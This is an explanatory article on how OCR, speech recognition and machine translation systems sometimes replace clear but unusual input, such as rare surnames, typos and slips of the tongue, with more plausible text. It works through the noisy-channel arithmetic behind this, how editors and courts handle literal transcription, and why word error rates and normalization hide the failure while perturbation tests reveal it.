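# When plausibility overrides the input in OCR, translation and transcription

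## How recognizers and translators combine evidence with expectation

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of writing into text that a computer can search and edit. Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. People use these systems to digitize old books, caption videos, take dictation and read foreign web pages.

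These systems all combine two sources of information, the evidence and the language prior. The evidence is what the image, sound or source text shows, and how strongly it favors one reading over another. The language prior is the probability the system assigns to a piece of text before taking the input into account. The two usually agree, and where the input is unclear, the prior supplies what is missing.

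When the input is clear but unusual, such as a rare surname, a misspelling, a dialect form or a slip of the tongue, the system may replace it with a more ordinary form, and nobody notices because the result reads smoothly. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page containing the typo "prbolem", which a modern system will often override and return as "problem". Some old and quite simple arithmetic helps explain why a well-built system would do this.

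### One formula for three tasks

OCR, speech recognition and translation can all be treated as a problem Claude Shannon set up in 1948, in which a receiver has to work out a message after a noisy channel has garbled it. In OCR, the channel is the printing and scanning that turn text into an image. In speech recognition, it is a human voice. To translate French into English, we pretend that the French sentence was originally in English and that a translator garbled it into French.

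The receiver wants the text that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

p(text given input) = p(input given text) × p(text) / p(input)

The input is the same whichever candidate text one considers, so the denominator cannot change the ranking and drops out:

**best text = the text that maximizes p(input given text) × p(text)**

The first factor, the probability that this text, if correct, would have produced this image or sound, represents the evidence. The second factor is the language prior. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, points out that speech recognition, OCR, spelling correction and translation can all use this formula, with only the channel model changing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace the practice of combining the two factors to work on OCR at IBM in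 1967.

In Chen's example, "he is too forbearing" and "he is two four baring" sound alike, so the recognizer chooses between them using the prior, which is higher for the first. "He is too forbearing" and "he is very forbearing" are about equally common, so the recognizer has to tell them apart by sound.

### A surname and a smudge

Now take a case where the factors disagree. A scanned letter contains the surname Thomsen. The image favors Thomsen over Thomson by 12 to 1, meaning that a word which looks like this is 12 times as likely to arise from a printed Thomsen as from a printed Thomson. In the system's training text, however, Thomson is 40 times as common. (The numbers are invented.) Multiplying the two factors gives

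odds for Thomsen = 12 × 1/40 = 0.3

Odds of 0.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. So the system writes Thomson with about 77% confidence, although the image favored the other reading.

If the prior is right, this is the best available policy, even though it looks like a blunder. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) base their whole method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* on the fact that choosing the most probable sentence minimizes the chance of error. One can check this by counting. Suppose there are 4,100 scanned names, 4,000 of them Thomson and 100 Thomsen. The doubtful letter looks like an "e" in 96% of the Thomsens and, because of bad ink, in 8% of the Thomsons, which could explain a ratio of 12 to 1. Two policies then perform as follows.

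| Policy | Thomsons wrong (of 4,000) | Thomsens wrong (of 100) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the image alone | 320 | 4 | 324 |
| Multiply the image by the prior | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The prior removes more than two thirds of the errors, but it also makes the system get every Thomsen wrong. Accuracy improves on average but gets worse for people with the rare name, and only for them, which can't be seen from the average alone.

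A sharper scan or a better prior could correct the Thomsen errors. Once the image favors Thomsen by more than 40 to 1, the system writes Thomsen, and at 400 to 1 it does so with about 91% confidence. If the letter came from an archive where the two names are equally common, the correct odds would be 12 to 1 for Thomsen, and a system still using the 40-to-1 prior would be wrong on twelve out of thirteen such images. The guarantee of fewest errors holds only when the prior matches the documents being read, and training text comes from other sources.

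The same multiplication often helps a system read damaged text correctly. If a smudge on the last word of "the sky was clear" runs the "c" and "l" together, the image might slightly favor "dear", by 2 to 1. But after "the sky was", "clear" might be 1,000 times as probable as "dear". The combined odds are then 500 to 1 for "clear", so the system restores the right word.

Jurafsky and Martin work through two spelling cases with measured probabilities. In the first, a writer has typed "acress". A prior based only on how common each word is picks "across", narrowly ahead of "actress". But the sentence read "stellar and versatile acress whose…", and a stronger prior that takes the neighboring words into account corrects the error by making "actress" well over a hundred times as probable as "across". In the second case, the typed phrase is "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength,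 and the typed letters favor it over "the" by more than 100,000 to 1, since people seldom mistype "the" in just that way. But after "two of", the prior favors "the" by nearly 5 million to 1, so "the" wins by about 35 to 1. The writer probably did mean "the", but the example shows that a strong prior can override even clearly typed letters. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the basic method tends to overcorrect, replacing correct but rare words, including names.

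### Where the prior sits

In older systems, the prior was a separate component. *Integrating Source-channel and Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2019) describes speech recognizers made up of independent modules: an acoustic model for p(sound given words) and a language model for p(words), which engineers estimate from text alone. Statistical translation systems were divided the same way. Brown and colleagues needed pairs of French and English sentences for their translation model, but only English text for their language model.

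They also tested how well a language model does with hardly any evidence. They cut 38 short English sentences into words, shuffled the words, and had a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, choose the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and preserved the meaning of another 8. The remaining 6 were garbage. According to the thesis *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018), later translation systems did not follow the formula strictly and combined the language model with several other components, but the language model was still a separate part that engineers could replace or whose weight they could adjust.

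OCR programs that work character by character, such as Tesseract, docTR and Kraken, are at the other extreme. Lee and colleagues credit such traditional OCR with "essentially none" of a language prior. That is nearly right, but an older experiment suggests a small correction, and following it takes two standard measures of error. Both count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the system's output into the correct reference text, then divide by the length of the reference:

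error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / length of the reference

The character error rate (CER) measures errors in characters, and the word error rate (WER) measures them in words. If the reference is "Received of Mr Thomsen" and the output has "Thomson", one of 22 characters is wrong (a CER of 4.5%) and one of four words is wrong (a WER of 25%). Insertions also count as errors, so a system that writes far too much can have an error rate above 100%.

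*Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (2018) tested a recognizer built on an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a line in sequence and carries information along. The test images showed sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, both as written and with their letters shuffled. A recognizer with no prior should do equally well on both. In Arial Narrow, the character error rate was 0.5% on the real sentences and 2.9% on the shuffled ones, so the network had learned a weak prior for English spelling along with the letter shapes. The gap was 1.4 percentage points in Times and only 0.2 in a bold comic font.

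It stays weak partly because of the way many of these programs produce their output. A common method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), labels each narrow slice of the input and treats the labels as independent of one another given the input, so the letters already written don't affect the next one. CTC is also used in speech recognition, and for this reason Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, consider it essential to add a separate language model there.

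Most current translators, many speech recognizers and the newest OCR systems use a different design, the encoder-decoder or something close to it. An encoder turns the input into a long series of numbers. A decoder then writes the output piece by piece, basing each piece on both the encoder's numbers and all the output so far. (In the older literature, "decoder" means the program that searches for the best text.) Neural translation usually drops the noisy channel, with its product of two factors, and estimates p(output given input) directly (University of Toronto, 2026).

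The decoder still has a prior. Jurafsky and Martin call it "essentially a conditional language model", and it learns which texts are common from its training transcripts, whether or not anyone intended it to. This learned prior is the system's internal language model. According to an account by its developers, which Jurafsky and Martin reprint, early versions of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper tended to write down plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training transcripts had included speakers' names. Thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking, so the names came from the prior. This is hallucination (plausible output that the input does not support) rather than overriding, because the audio held no evidence of the name to override.

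A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a large language model, which writes the transcription. The language model has usually learned from vast amounts of text before it processes any image, so the VLM's prior reflects far more text than any collection of transcribed pages could supply. Lee and colleagues rank general-purpose VLMs as having the strongest priors, followed by VLMs with further training on documents, and then traditional OCR. Their error tests mostly support this ranking. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) add that the task constrains the alphabet and length of a traditional recognizer's output more tightly than those of a VLM's output, which is open-ended.

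### Writing one token at a time

A decoder writes its output as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In *Machine Translation*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how one Google system divided "Jet makers feud". It kept "makers" whole but split "Jet" into "J" and "et", and "feud" into "fe" and "ud". A rare surname is likely to need several tokens, and the prior influences each of them.

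At every step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In a simplified version of the Thomsen example where each token is a single letter, the decoder has written "Thoms" and must continue with "e" or "o". On the logarithmic scale, the evidence favors "e" by ln 12, about 2.5, and the prior favors "o" by ln 40, about 3.7, so the logit for "o" is 1.2 higher. In an old modular system, an engineer could have read off the 2.5 and the 3.7 separately. A fused network yields only the 1.2, which could equally come from a blurred image with a mild prior or a sharp image with an extreme one. Much of the difficulty in diagnosing and repairing these systems comes from this ambiguity.

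The system still has to choose a token at each step, and greedy decoding takes the most probable one. This can miss the most probable sequence, as a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. In it, the first word is "yes" with probability 0.5 or "ok" with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding takes "yes", whose best continuation has probability 0.4, for a sequence probability of 0.20. But "ok" has a continuation with probability 0.7, for a sequence probability of 0.28. Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial outputs, typically 5 to 10 in translation, and extending them all before it discards any.

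Beam search does not help recover "Thomsen", though. Brown and colleagues separate failures of search, where the program misses the highest-scoring text, from failures of modeling, where the highest-scoring text is wrong. The error here is a failure of modeling. "Thomson" has the higher score, so a more thorough search will only find it more reliably.

During training, the decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens at each step, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it receives only the tokens it has already written. If it writes "Thomson" in the first line of a letter, that word becomes part of the context for every later line, and the prior for "Thomson" may well be stronger the next time the name appears.

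## What counts as overriding the input, and when correction is wanted

A system that reads a smudged Thomsen as Thomson is making a reasonable bet. A system that turns a sharply printed "prbolem" into "problem" had no need to bet, because the page leaves no doubt about its letters. Overriding means an error of this kind, where the evidence was good enough and the system went against it. Three conditions define it:

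1. The input is enough to settle the reading.
2. The output departs from that reading.
3. The departure runs toward something more expected.

The input is enough when a reader who knows the script or language could tell what is there by looking or listening closely, without relying on what people usually write. Knowing the script matters, for example, in a 1789 letter shown in the US National Archives' *Transcription Tips*, a guide for volunteers. The word "house" in it looks like "houfe" to modern readers because the old long s resembles an f. A system that writes "house" here has not overridden the input, because the clerk did write an s.

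There is no exact threshold for sufficient evidence. Odds of 12 to 1, as for the smudged Thomsen, leave too much doubt. At 10,000 to 1 most people would call the matter settled, although a prior as strong as the one against "thew" would still outweigh those odds.

### What happens when a condition fails

If a coffee stain covers a word in a letter and the system writes "house" in its place, this is gap-filling, because the input did not show what the word was. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found in *When Low CER is Not Enough* that VLMs tended to do this on unreadable parts of Uruguayan archive scans, even when instructed to mark such text as unreadable.

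Lee and colleagues distinguish filling gaps from overriding the input by comparing their test with an earlier one. In the earlier test, He and colleagues blurred, covered or faded parts of document images to measure whether a system recognizes when text is unreadable. The correct answer left out any character that nobody could read. Lee and colleagues instead changed the letters and printed them at full legibility, so the text was improbable but readable. A system should mark unreadable text with a label such as "[illegible]" and copy altered words exactly. It could learn to mark all the unreadable text and still correct every altered word.

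The second condition excludes correct output, even when the prior strongly favored a different reading. A departure can omit or insert words as well as substitute them. In his *French and Italian Notebooks*, Nathaniel Hawthorne wrote "of" at the end of a line and again at the start of the next, and elsewhere he wrote "a little more less", leaving out "or". Kline and her co-author describe in *The Conventions of Textual Treatment* how his modern editors corrected both slips and recorded the changes. A system that made the same corrections without recording them would be overriding the input by omission in the first case and by insertion in the second.

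A system that reads "cold" as "eold" has simply misread the word. The language prior is not to blame, because "eold" is less expected than "cold". Gardella and colleagues make a similar distinction. Under their working definition, an error is a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible and either lacks direct visual evidence or contradicts it. Mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a degraded image remains an ordinary recognition error. Gap-filling produces text that lacks visual evidence, and overriding produces text that contradicts it.

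A single error is not always enough to identify the cause. A recognizer could misread "ear" as "car" because two letters look similar or because it favors the more common word. A pattern across many errors is better evidence. A recognizer that merely confuses "e" with "o" will change some Thomsens to Thomsons and some Thomsons to Thomsens. If it changes a tenth of the Thomsens and almost none of the Thomsons, the prior is the more likely cause.

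When a speech recognizer writes "Thank you" over ten seconds of silence, it hallucinates without overriding the input. The input is clear (nobody spoke) and the output departs from it, but as with Whisper's invented speaker names, there was no spoken form for the output to replace. Hallucination and overriding also have different remedies. A program that detects speech could discard the invented "Thank you", but it would let a slip of the tongue through, because a slip is speech.

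| Input | Output | Name |
|---|---|---|
| "prbolem", clearly printed | prbolem | Faithful output |
| "prbolem", clearly printed | problem | Overriding |
| "cold", clearly printed | eold | Misreading |
| A word hidden by a stain | house | Gap-filling |
| Ten seconds of silence | Thank you | Output over silence |

### The word on the page and the word in the writer's mind

The three conditions leave open whether anybody wanted the change. Errors can enter at two steps between a writer's thought and a digital image. The writer may mean "problem" but type "prbolem", and the scan of the page may be blurred. Transcription tries to recover the typed text from the image, while correction also tries to recover the word the writer intended. Shannon's formula covers both jobs, depending on whether we treat the typed text or the intended word as the message. So a spelling corrector is right to change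 "two of thew" to "two of the", but a system meant to transcribe the page would be wrong to do so.

Scholarly editors have long kept these targets apart. Literary editors often try to reconstruct an author's final intentions, and Kline and her co-author point out that the resulting text may never have existed on any page. Documentary editors, who publish letters and records as evidence for historians, present what the author wrote rather than what the author might have written given a chance to revise.

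If a user asks for corrections, a system can meet all three conditions without doing anything wrong. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, collected images containing real spelling mistakes, such as "quite" for "quiet". Their prompt asked for a list pairing each misspelled word with its correction, which preserved the original spelling. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fixed every error in only about 26% of the images that contained any, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 22%.

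### Hard cases

Suppose a contract reads "the supplier shall now be liable for delays". The drafter may have meant "not", and a system with a strong prior for legal phrasing might write "not". That would override the input and quietly settle a question that belongs to the parties or a court. Even a harmless typo such as "recieve" should stay, because anyone using the transcript as evidence needs to know what the parties signed. Lee and colleagues include legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts among the material that may need literal transcription.

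In a learner's essay, the errors are often what the teacher is looking for. "He goed home" shows that the pupil has learned the rule for the past tense and applied it too widely, and correcting it to "He went home" would hide this. The same pupil might welcome the correction in a letter to a landlord.

In a reading test, a speech recognizer should transcribe what the child says, even if the child meant to say something else. Suppose the passage has "the horse ran home" and a child reading aloud clearly says "the house ran home". The child was trying to read "horse", so correcting the transcript would match the child's intention. But the test measures how the child's reading differs from the passage, and the correction would give the child credit for a misread word.

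When a misspelling is deliberate, the writer intended what is on the page, so nothing justifies correcting it. The narrator of Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* heads his early entries "progris riport", and his spelling improves as his intelligence rises, so correcting the early entries would remove part of the plot.

An author's accidental slip is harder to judge, because the author would probably have welcomed the correction. Some editors keep the slip and write "sic" after it to confirm that it is in the source. *Transcriptional implicature* (Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux, 2026) reports that the editors of William Penn's papers keep misspellings and slips without adding "sic", and explain a misspelling in a footnote if it obscures the sense. A mark like "sic" would be more useful in machine output than in a printed edition, because someone who sees "recieve" in an OCR transcript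 cannot tell whether the writer or the machine made the mistake.

Finally, a word may be ambiguous. A handwritten letter might be an i or a j, even on close inspection. Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues assign such a letter to a combined type, "i/j". They note that transcribers in doubt tend to assume correct spelling and good grammar, a habit known as the principle of charity. A system that does the same is not overriding the input, because the input fits more than one reading. Ideally it would also mark the reading as uncertain. Volunteers on FromThePage, a website for transcribing manuscripts, put a guess in brackets with a question mark, as in "[Galeola?]".

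Translation complicates all of these cases, because a misspelled French word has no ready-made misspelled English counterpart.

### How courts, archives and editors decide

Professional transcribers face the same question and have not settled on one answer. The Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, which governs transcripts in US federal courts, requires reporters to keep grammatical errors, misstatements and badly built sentences as spoken. Reporters normally leave out stutters, false starts and "uhms" for readability, but must include them if omitting them could change the meaning. If a judge orders testimony struck from the record, both the testimony and the order stay in the transcript. The Judicial Conference is stricter about gaps than the archives are. It calls the label "inaudible" highly undesirable and allows it only when transcription is impossible. This restriction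 might tempt a transcriber to guess.

Commercial transcribers distinguish strict verbatim, which keeps every stumble, from clean verbatim, which removes them. One company's guide, *verbatim clean vs strict*, assigns strict verbatim to police work and clean verbatim to most other jobs. In its example of clean verbatim, a speaker says "he" three times and breaks off midway through "saying", but the transcript reads "I think he was saying that he isn't coming." Another guide, *Clean Verbatim*, covers depositions, in which witnesses give sworn testimony outside court, and prescribes full (strict) verbatim for the witness and clean verbatim for the lawyers in the same transcript.

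*Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum for manuscripts, from graphetic transcription, which keeps each variant letter shape and the original punctuation and abbreviations, to normalized text. Editors call a transcription diplomatic if it stays close to the document. According to Driscoll (2006), in the University of Antwerp's *transcription (level)*, the strictest diplomatic transcriptions leave even apparent slips of the pen uncorrected. Driscoll doubts whether the most heavily modernized texts still count as transcriptions.

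American editors use "diplomatic" a little more loosely. They may supply a missing word or expand an abbreviation, but only inside brackets. Kline and her co-author call this overt emendation, as opposed to silent emendation, which is not marked in the text itself. Some editions provide two texts. The University of Zurich handbook chapter *03 Transkription* places a normalized reading version beside the diplomatic one and requires editors to document in detail what they count as "incorrect" or "outdated".

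The University of Hull likewise advises researchers to choose their conventions, record them and apply them consistently. Automatic correction does not meet that standard. In tests by Gardella and colleagues, one VLM corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, despite a prompt to preserve spelling. The result is neither a diplomatic transcription nor a normalized one.

### The case for correction, and the reply

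Still, there is a good case for correction. Most readers of a caption or a scanned recipe want clean text, and Driscoll says strict diplomatic editions are often nearly unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the old conventions. Correct spelling also makes documents easier to find. A search for "Milwaukee" will miss a letter that has "Milwakee", so the National Archives encourages volunteers to add the correct spelling as a tag and leave the transcription as written.

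Following the writer's intention may also be better than reproducing the exact text. When Julian Boyd and Lyman Butterfield edited Thomas Jefferson's papers in the 1940s, they silently printed most ampersands as "and", because an eighteenth-century printer would have done so and Jefferson would have expected it.

Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues observe that a transcript which silently fixes slips can differ from its source letter by letter and still match it word by word. "Prbolem" and "problem" are arguably the same word, mistyped in the first case. This seems right, and it explains why many corrections do little harm. But the argument works only if the system has found the word the writer meant. Changing "Thomsen" to "Thomson" or "now" to "not" can replace the intended word with a different one.

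Appealing to a writer's intention also requires knowing the writer. Butterfield emended the letters of the Adams family's women much more lightly, since many of them had not received a conventional education and the printers' rules would have erased nuances. Kline and her co-author describe how some other editors applied the Jefferson rules to semiliterate writers and so obscured most of the original flavor. A general-purpose OCR system usually knows far less about a writer than those editors did.

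The main objection to silent correction is that nobody can undo it from the output alone. "Prbolem", "porblem" and "problem" all become "problem", and the transcript doesn't show which one was on the page. A user who has a faithful transcript can still run a spelling corrector on it later. A transcriber can also keep both forms, as FromThePage volunteers may do by typing "werk [work]".

The existence of the original image is a weak defence of correction, because readers may not have access to it. Boyd and Butterfield expected microfilm to give readers access to the originals. The Library of Congress did film its own Jefferson papers, but no companion edition of those held elsewhere ever appeared. Even readers who have the image must compare it with the transcript word by word, because an unmarked change could be anywhere.

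This suggests that the user should choose, but users often give no instruction either way. In their tests, Lee and colleagues asked general-purpose VLMs to extract all the text and gave no guidance about errors. Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues propose that readers assume, unless told otherwise, that a transcript contains the same text as its source. They also note that Penn's editors thought it worth stating that they had kept errors, which suggests that not every reader takes this for granted. So an instruction just to "extract" text is somewhat ambiguous. Literal transcription is the safer default, because a user can clean up a literal transcript later but can't recover the original spelling from a corrected one.

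## Why ordinary error rates miss the failure, and which tests reveal it

People usually choose between OCR systems by comparing error rates, which overriding barely affects. The English test pages that Lee and colleagues built average 3,531 characters and 599 words. If a system writes "Thomson" for "Thomsen" once on such a page, the mistake adds 1/3,531 to its CER, or about 0.03%, and 1/599 to its WER, or about 0.17%. Writing "tha" for "the" adds the same amounts, even though any reader can correct that mistake, while "Thomson" looks correct.

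The same arithmetic applies to a whole class of words:

**added WER = share of words in the class × extra error rate on that class**

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven speech recognizers on English dictation in which 183 of the 10,776 words (1.7%) belonged to names. Deepgram had the largest gap in accuracy between name words and other words, getting 81.4% of the name words right and 91.1% of the others. Because names made up so little of the text, this 9.7-point gap added only about 0.2 points to Deepgram's word error rate.

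Most test sets also consist of clean, ordinary text, which contains few implausible words for a system to override. Two of the models Lee and colleagues tested each got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, yet one got five times as many scrambled words wrong as the other.

### Clean-up before scoring

Before comparing a system's output with the reference, most evaluators apply scoring normalization, which uses a program to remove differences they consider harmless from both texts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, lists normalization rules for English that many later evaluations have borrowed. Some of these rules erase the kind of change a system makes when it replaces its input with something more plausible.

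| Rule | Speaker or script has | System writes | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "um", "uh", "hmm" and similar | um yes | yes | 0 |
| Expand contractions | you're late | you are late | 0 |
| Convert British spelling to American | the colour | the color | 0 |
| Strip diacritics | Zoë | Zoe | 0 |

Hugging Face (2022), a company that hosts AI models, extended these rules in the scoring code for its public ranking of speech recognizers. The code deletes more fillers, turns "gonna" into "going to", and maps common spelling variants of a name to a single form. If its list of variants paired Thomsen with Thomson, swapping one for the other would not count as an error. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a paper about the ranking, lists removing fillers and standardizing spelling among the scoring steps.

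*Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) shows how text clean-up changes the WER for a learner's sentence, "he bought um twenty ga- games". The recognizer's output had a WER of 50% before any clean-up and 0% after clean-up with Whisper's normalizer. In the paper's illustration, the normalizer reduces the reference to "he bought 20 games". (The fragment "ga-" disappears too, although none of Whisper's published rules removes cut-off words.) The WER was 33% when the researchers removed only capitals and punctuation and replaced each hesitation with a common marker. Language examiners want to hear the hesitations, so the 0% figure is the least useful of the three to them.

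Evaluators have good reasons to normalize transcripts. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% on raw transcripts and 11.29% on the same transcripts without capitals and punctuation, so nearly half of the raw error came from formatting rather than misheard words. Whisper's fuller normalization rules, with some additions for German, lowered the average only slightly more, to 10.16%. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of speech that switches between languages, deletes fillers because human transcribers write them inconsistently. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) found that transcribers also both miss and invent word fragments more often than other words of similar frequency.

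Normalization does not necessarily change which system looks best. When Mansoor and colleagues rescored their quiet English dictations with Whisper's normalizer, every WER fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. However, the normalizer's rules remove the evidence of whether a recognizer keeps fillers, British spellings or accent marks. *AfriSwitch* gives an example from tonal languages, where stripping the diacritics credits a system with recognizing a word it did not distinguish from similar words.

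The sensible fix is to switch off only the normalization rules that affect the feature being tested. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) introduced a normalizer that does this. On the paper's capitalization and punctuation test, one recognizer's WER rose from 3.59% to 10.08% once the normalizer stopped converting everything to lower case. The scoring tool in *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024) instead stores each original word beside its normalized form and records which rule changed it, so that an evaluator can examine the discarded differences later.

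### References that somebody has tidied

Even with careful scoring, a recognizer can get a better error rate by overriding the audio if the reference transcript already contains the correction. Suppose a child reads "the house ran home" when the passage has "horse". If the person who prepared the reference corrected the slip without noting it, a recognizer that writes "horse" has a word error rate of 0%, while one that faithfully writes "house" has a rate of 25%.

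Test sets differ in whether their reference transcripts include fillers such as "um" and "you know", and their documentation often doesn't mention it. Koluguri and colleagues point out that the references for AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, keep fillers, while those for SPGISpeech, a financial collection, leave them out. Dropping fillers will therefore raise a recognizer's error rate on AMI and lower it on SPGISpeech.

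Scoring against two references can avoid the problem. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 recognizers on stuttered speech against a verbatim transcript and a cleaned transcript of the intended message. An NVIDIA recognizer based on CTC ranked first on the verbatim reference, with a WER of 17.2%, but fifth on the cleaned one, with 27.4%. The paper also reviewed work from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one paper that had evaluated both.

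Mansoor and colleagues did something similar with a reader who repeated words and made self-corrections while dictating from a script. Google's Gemini recognizer had a WER of 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against what the reader actually said. In its clean-up mode, which removes repeats and self-corrections, the WER was 3.9% against the script and 4.6% against the actual speech. To produce the transcript of the actual speech, a program proposed departures from the script wherever several recognizers had transcribed the same one, and a single listener checked the proposals and corrected the rest by hand. The weakness is that if most recognizers overrode a slip in the same way, the program would have proposed nothing, and only the listener could have caught it.

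### The perturbation test

A more direct method is to create the unusual text on purpose, so that the correct answer is known exactly. A perturbation test works like this:

1. Take clean text and pick some of its words.
2. Alter those words, keeping a record of both forms.
3. Render the altered text as a sharp page image, or have someone speak it.
4. Run the system and score its output against the altered text.
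5. Run it on the clean version too, and subtract that error rate.

Lee and colleagues' FaithC4 benchmark alters words of at least four letters until about 5% of the characters on a page have changed. It shuffles a word's inner letters ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), replaces every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"), or swaps some letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). The altered string is the right answer, so a system that returns "standard" has made an error. The random version is a control. It resembles no word, so there is no likely word for the prior to favor, and errors on it mostly reflect trouble with strange strings.

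The subtraction in the last step removes mistakes the system would have made anyway. It only works if both error rates come from the same pages, so Lee and colleagues drop a page if the system refused, produced endless repetition or otherwise broke down on any version of it. This is fair, but it makes systems that often break down look better than they are. For one model, only 255 of the 500 Chinese pages remained.

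Translation needs a different test design because there is no single correct output to score against. Speech tests also need extra care, because a speech synthesizer might pronounce an odd spelling as the ordinary word, in which case transcribing it as that word would be correct.

### Sorting the errors

In an invented example, a 600-word page contains 44 altered words. A system makes 2 errors on the clean version and 12 on the altered one, so its WER rises by 10/600, or 1.7 percentage points. It may have changed ten altered words back to the originals, or it may have misread ten odd strings and restored none. To find out, we have to check what it wrote for each altered word. Suppose 6 of the 12 errors fall on altered words, as follows.

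| What the system wrote | Words | Share of altered words | Share of errors on altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered form, exactly | 38 | 86% | n/a |
| The original word | 3 | 7% | 50% |
| Something near the altered form | 2 | 5% | 33% |
| Neither | 1 | 2% | 17% |

Only the three restored words are clear cases of rewriting, the kind of overriding that turns an altered word back into the ordinary word it came from. Lee and colleagues sort errors similarly. They call an output "close" if it is within two edits of the altered form, and they divide the rest by whether they share at least half their characters with that form.

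The check for restored words has to come before the check for closeness. Because "stsndord" differs from "standard" by only two letters, a program that tested for closeness first would count a fully restored word as an ordinary misreading. Even with the right order, a half-repaired word such as "stsndard" is counted as close, not restored. A strong prior might also replace the altered word with a third word that suits the sentence better, which wouldn't count as restored either. The count of restored words is therefore closer to a minimum for overriding than to an estimate of it.

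In speech tests, natural slips of the tongue can replace artificial alterations. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) uses 5,300 slips from podcasts, each labelled with the word the speaker said and the word the speaker meant. A program classifies each transcription as faithful if it contains the spoken word, corrected if it contains the intended word, and incorrect otherwise. In a spot check, the program classified 85% of cases properly, so small differences between categories are weak evidence. The podcasts had no full reference transcripts, so there was no ordinary WER to subtract. The paper defines accuracy as faithful plus corrected, so a recognizer that overrode every slip would score 100%. Measuring overriding therefore requires separate figures for the two categories.

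### Scoring only the words in question

When names are the main concern, the simplest way to avoid the dilution in WER is to score only the names. Capital letters alone don't identify them. In the scripts that Mansoor and colleagues used, only 156 of the 327 words capitalized mid-sentence were names, so the researchers needed a written rule to decide what counted. They also have a category for near-misses, meaning wrong words of four or more letters that are off by one or two letters. That category includes both "Thomson" for "Thomsen" and "request" for "requests", which is a good reason to count names separately.

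For hesitations, *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) aligns the output with a verbatim reference and labels each unmatched token by its form. Cut-off words end in a hyphen, fillers are in brackets, and repetitions duplicate the matched word that follows. In "the the problem", either "the" could be the repetition, so the rule treats the last as fluent and any earlier ones as repetitions.

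Narrow scores are noisy because they are based on few words. Deepgram's 9.7-point gap on names has a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 16.7 points. Five other systems had gaps of 4.8 to 6.5 points, but none remained statistically significant after Mansoor and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

### How far to trust a perturbation test

The most serious doubt about the method is that a rise in error might have nothing to do with repair. Karamolegkou and colleagues, who ran perturbation tests on Greek and Arabic, say that their results fit repair but could also reflect sensitivity to unfamiliar character sequences. When they shuffled whole words and left the letters alone, the VLMs' median error rose by at most 1.65 points, compared with at least 10.55 points when they changed letters. This shows that altered words caused the VLMs more trouble than altered word order, but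 not whether the VLMs repaired those words or just found them hard to read. The traditional recognizers' error also rose on altered letters, by 2.5 to 6 points, which suggests that odd strings are somewhat harder for any recognizer.

Outcome sorting answers much of this doubt. A system that was only confused by "sdanartd" would very rarely land on "standard" by accident.

Lookalike letters make overriding hard to identify. A system overrides its input only if the input settles the reading, and Lee and colleagues say that their pages always do. Yet their substitutions include "rn" for "m", and they describe such pairs as "visually indistinguishable at typical reading sizes". A system that reads "rnodern" as "modern" at that size has made a sensible guess. Scrambled words are better evidence of overriding, since nobody who looks closely could mistake "sdanartd" for "standard".

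The test material is also artificial. Rendered pages have no stains, faded ink or handwriting. In Arabic, a letter's shape depends on its neighbors, so shuffling letters also changes their shapes. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured these changes and found that they did not consistently explain the errors, but could not rule out some effect. The scrambled words are also stranger than most real mistakes. "Recieve" is much closer to a real word than "sdanartd", so a system might be more likely to correct it. If so, scrambling would understate the problem.

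Lee and colleagues made one check on real documents, asking 12 systems to extract product codes such as B0CNSR37BD from 150 PDFs. Systems whose performance had dropped more on random letters also tended to extract the codes less accurately (a rank correlation of −0.76). This is some evidence that the random-letter condition predicts performance on real documents, but it is little evidence about rewriting, because a product code has no ordinary word behind it to restore.

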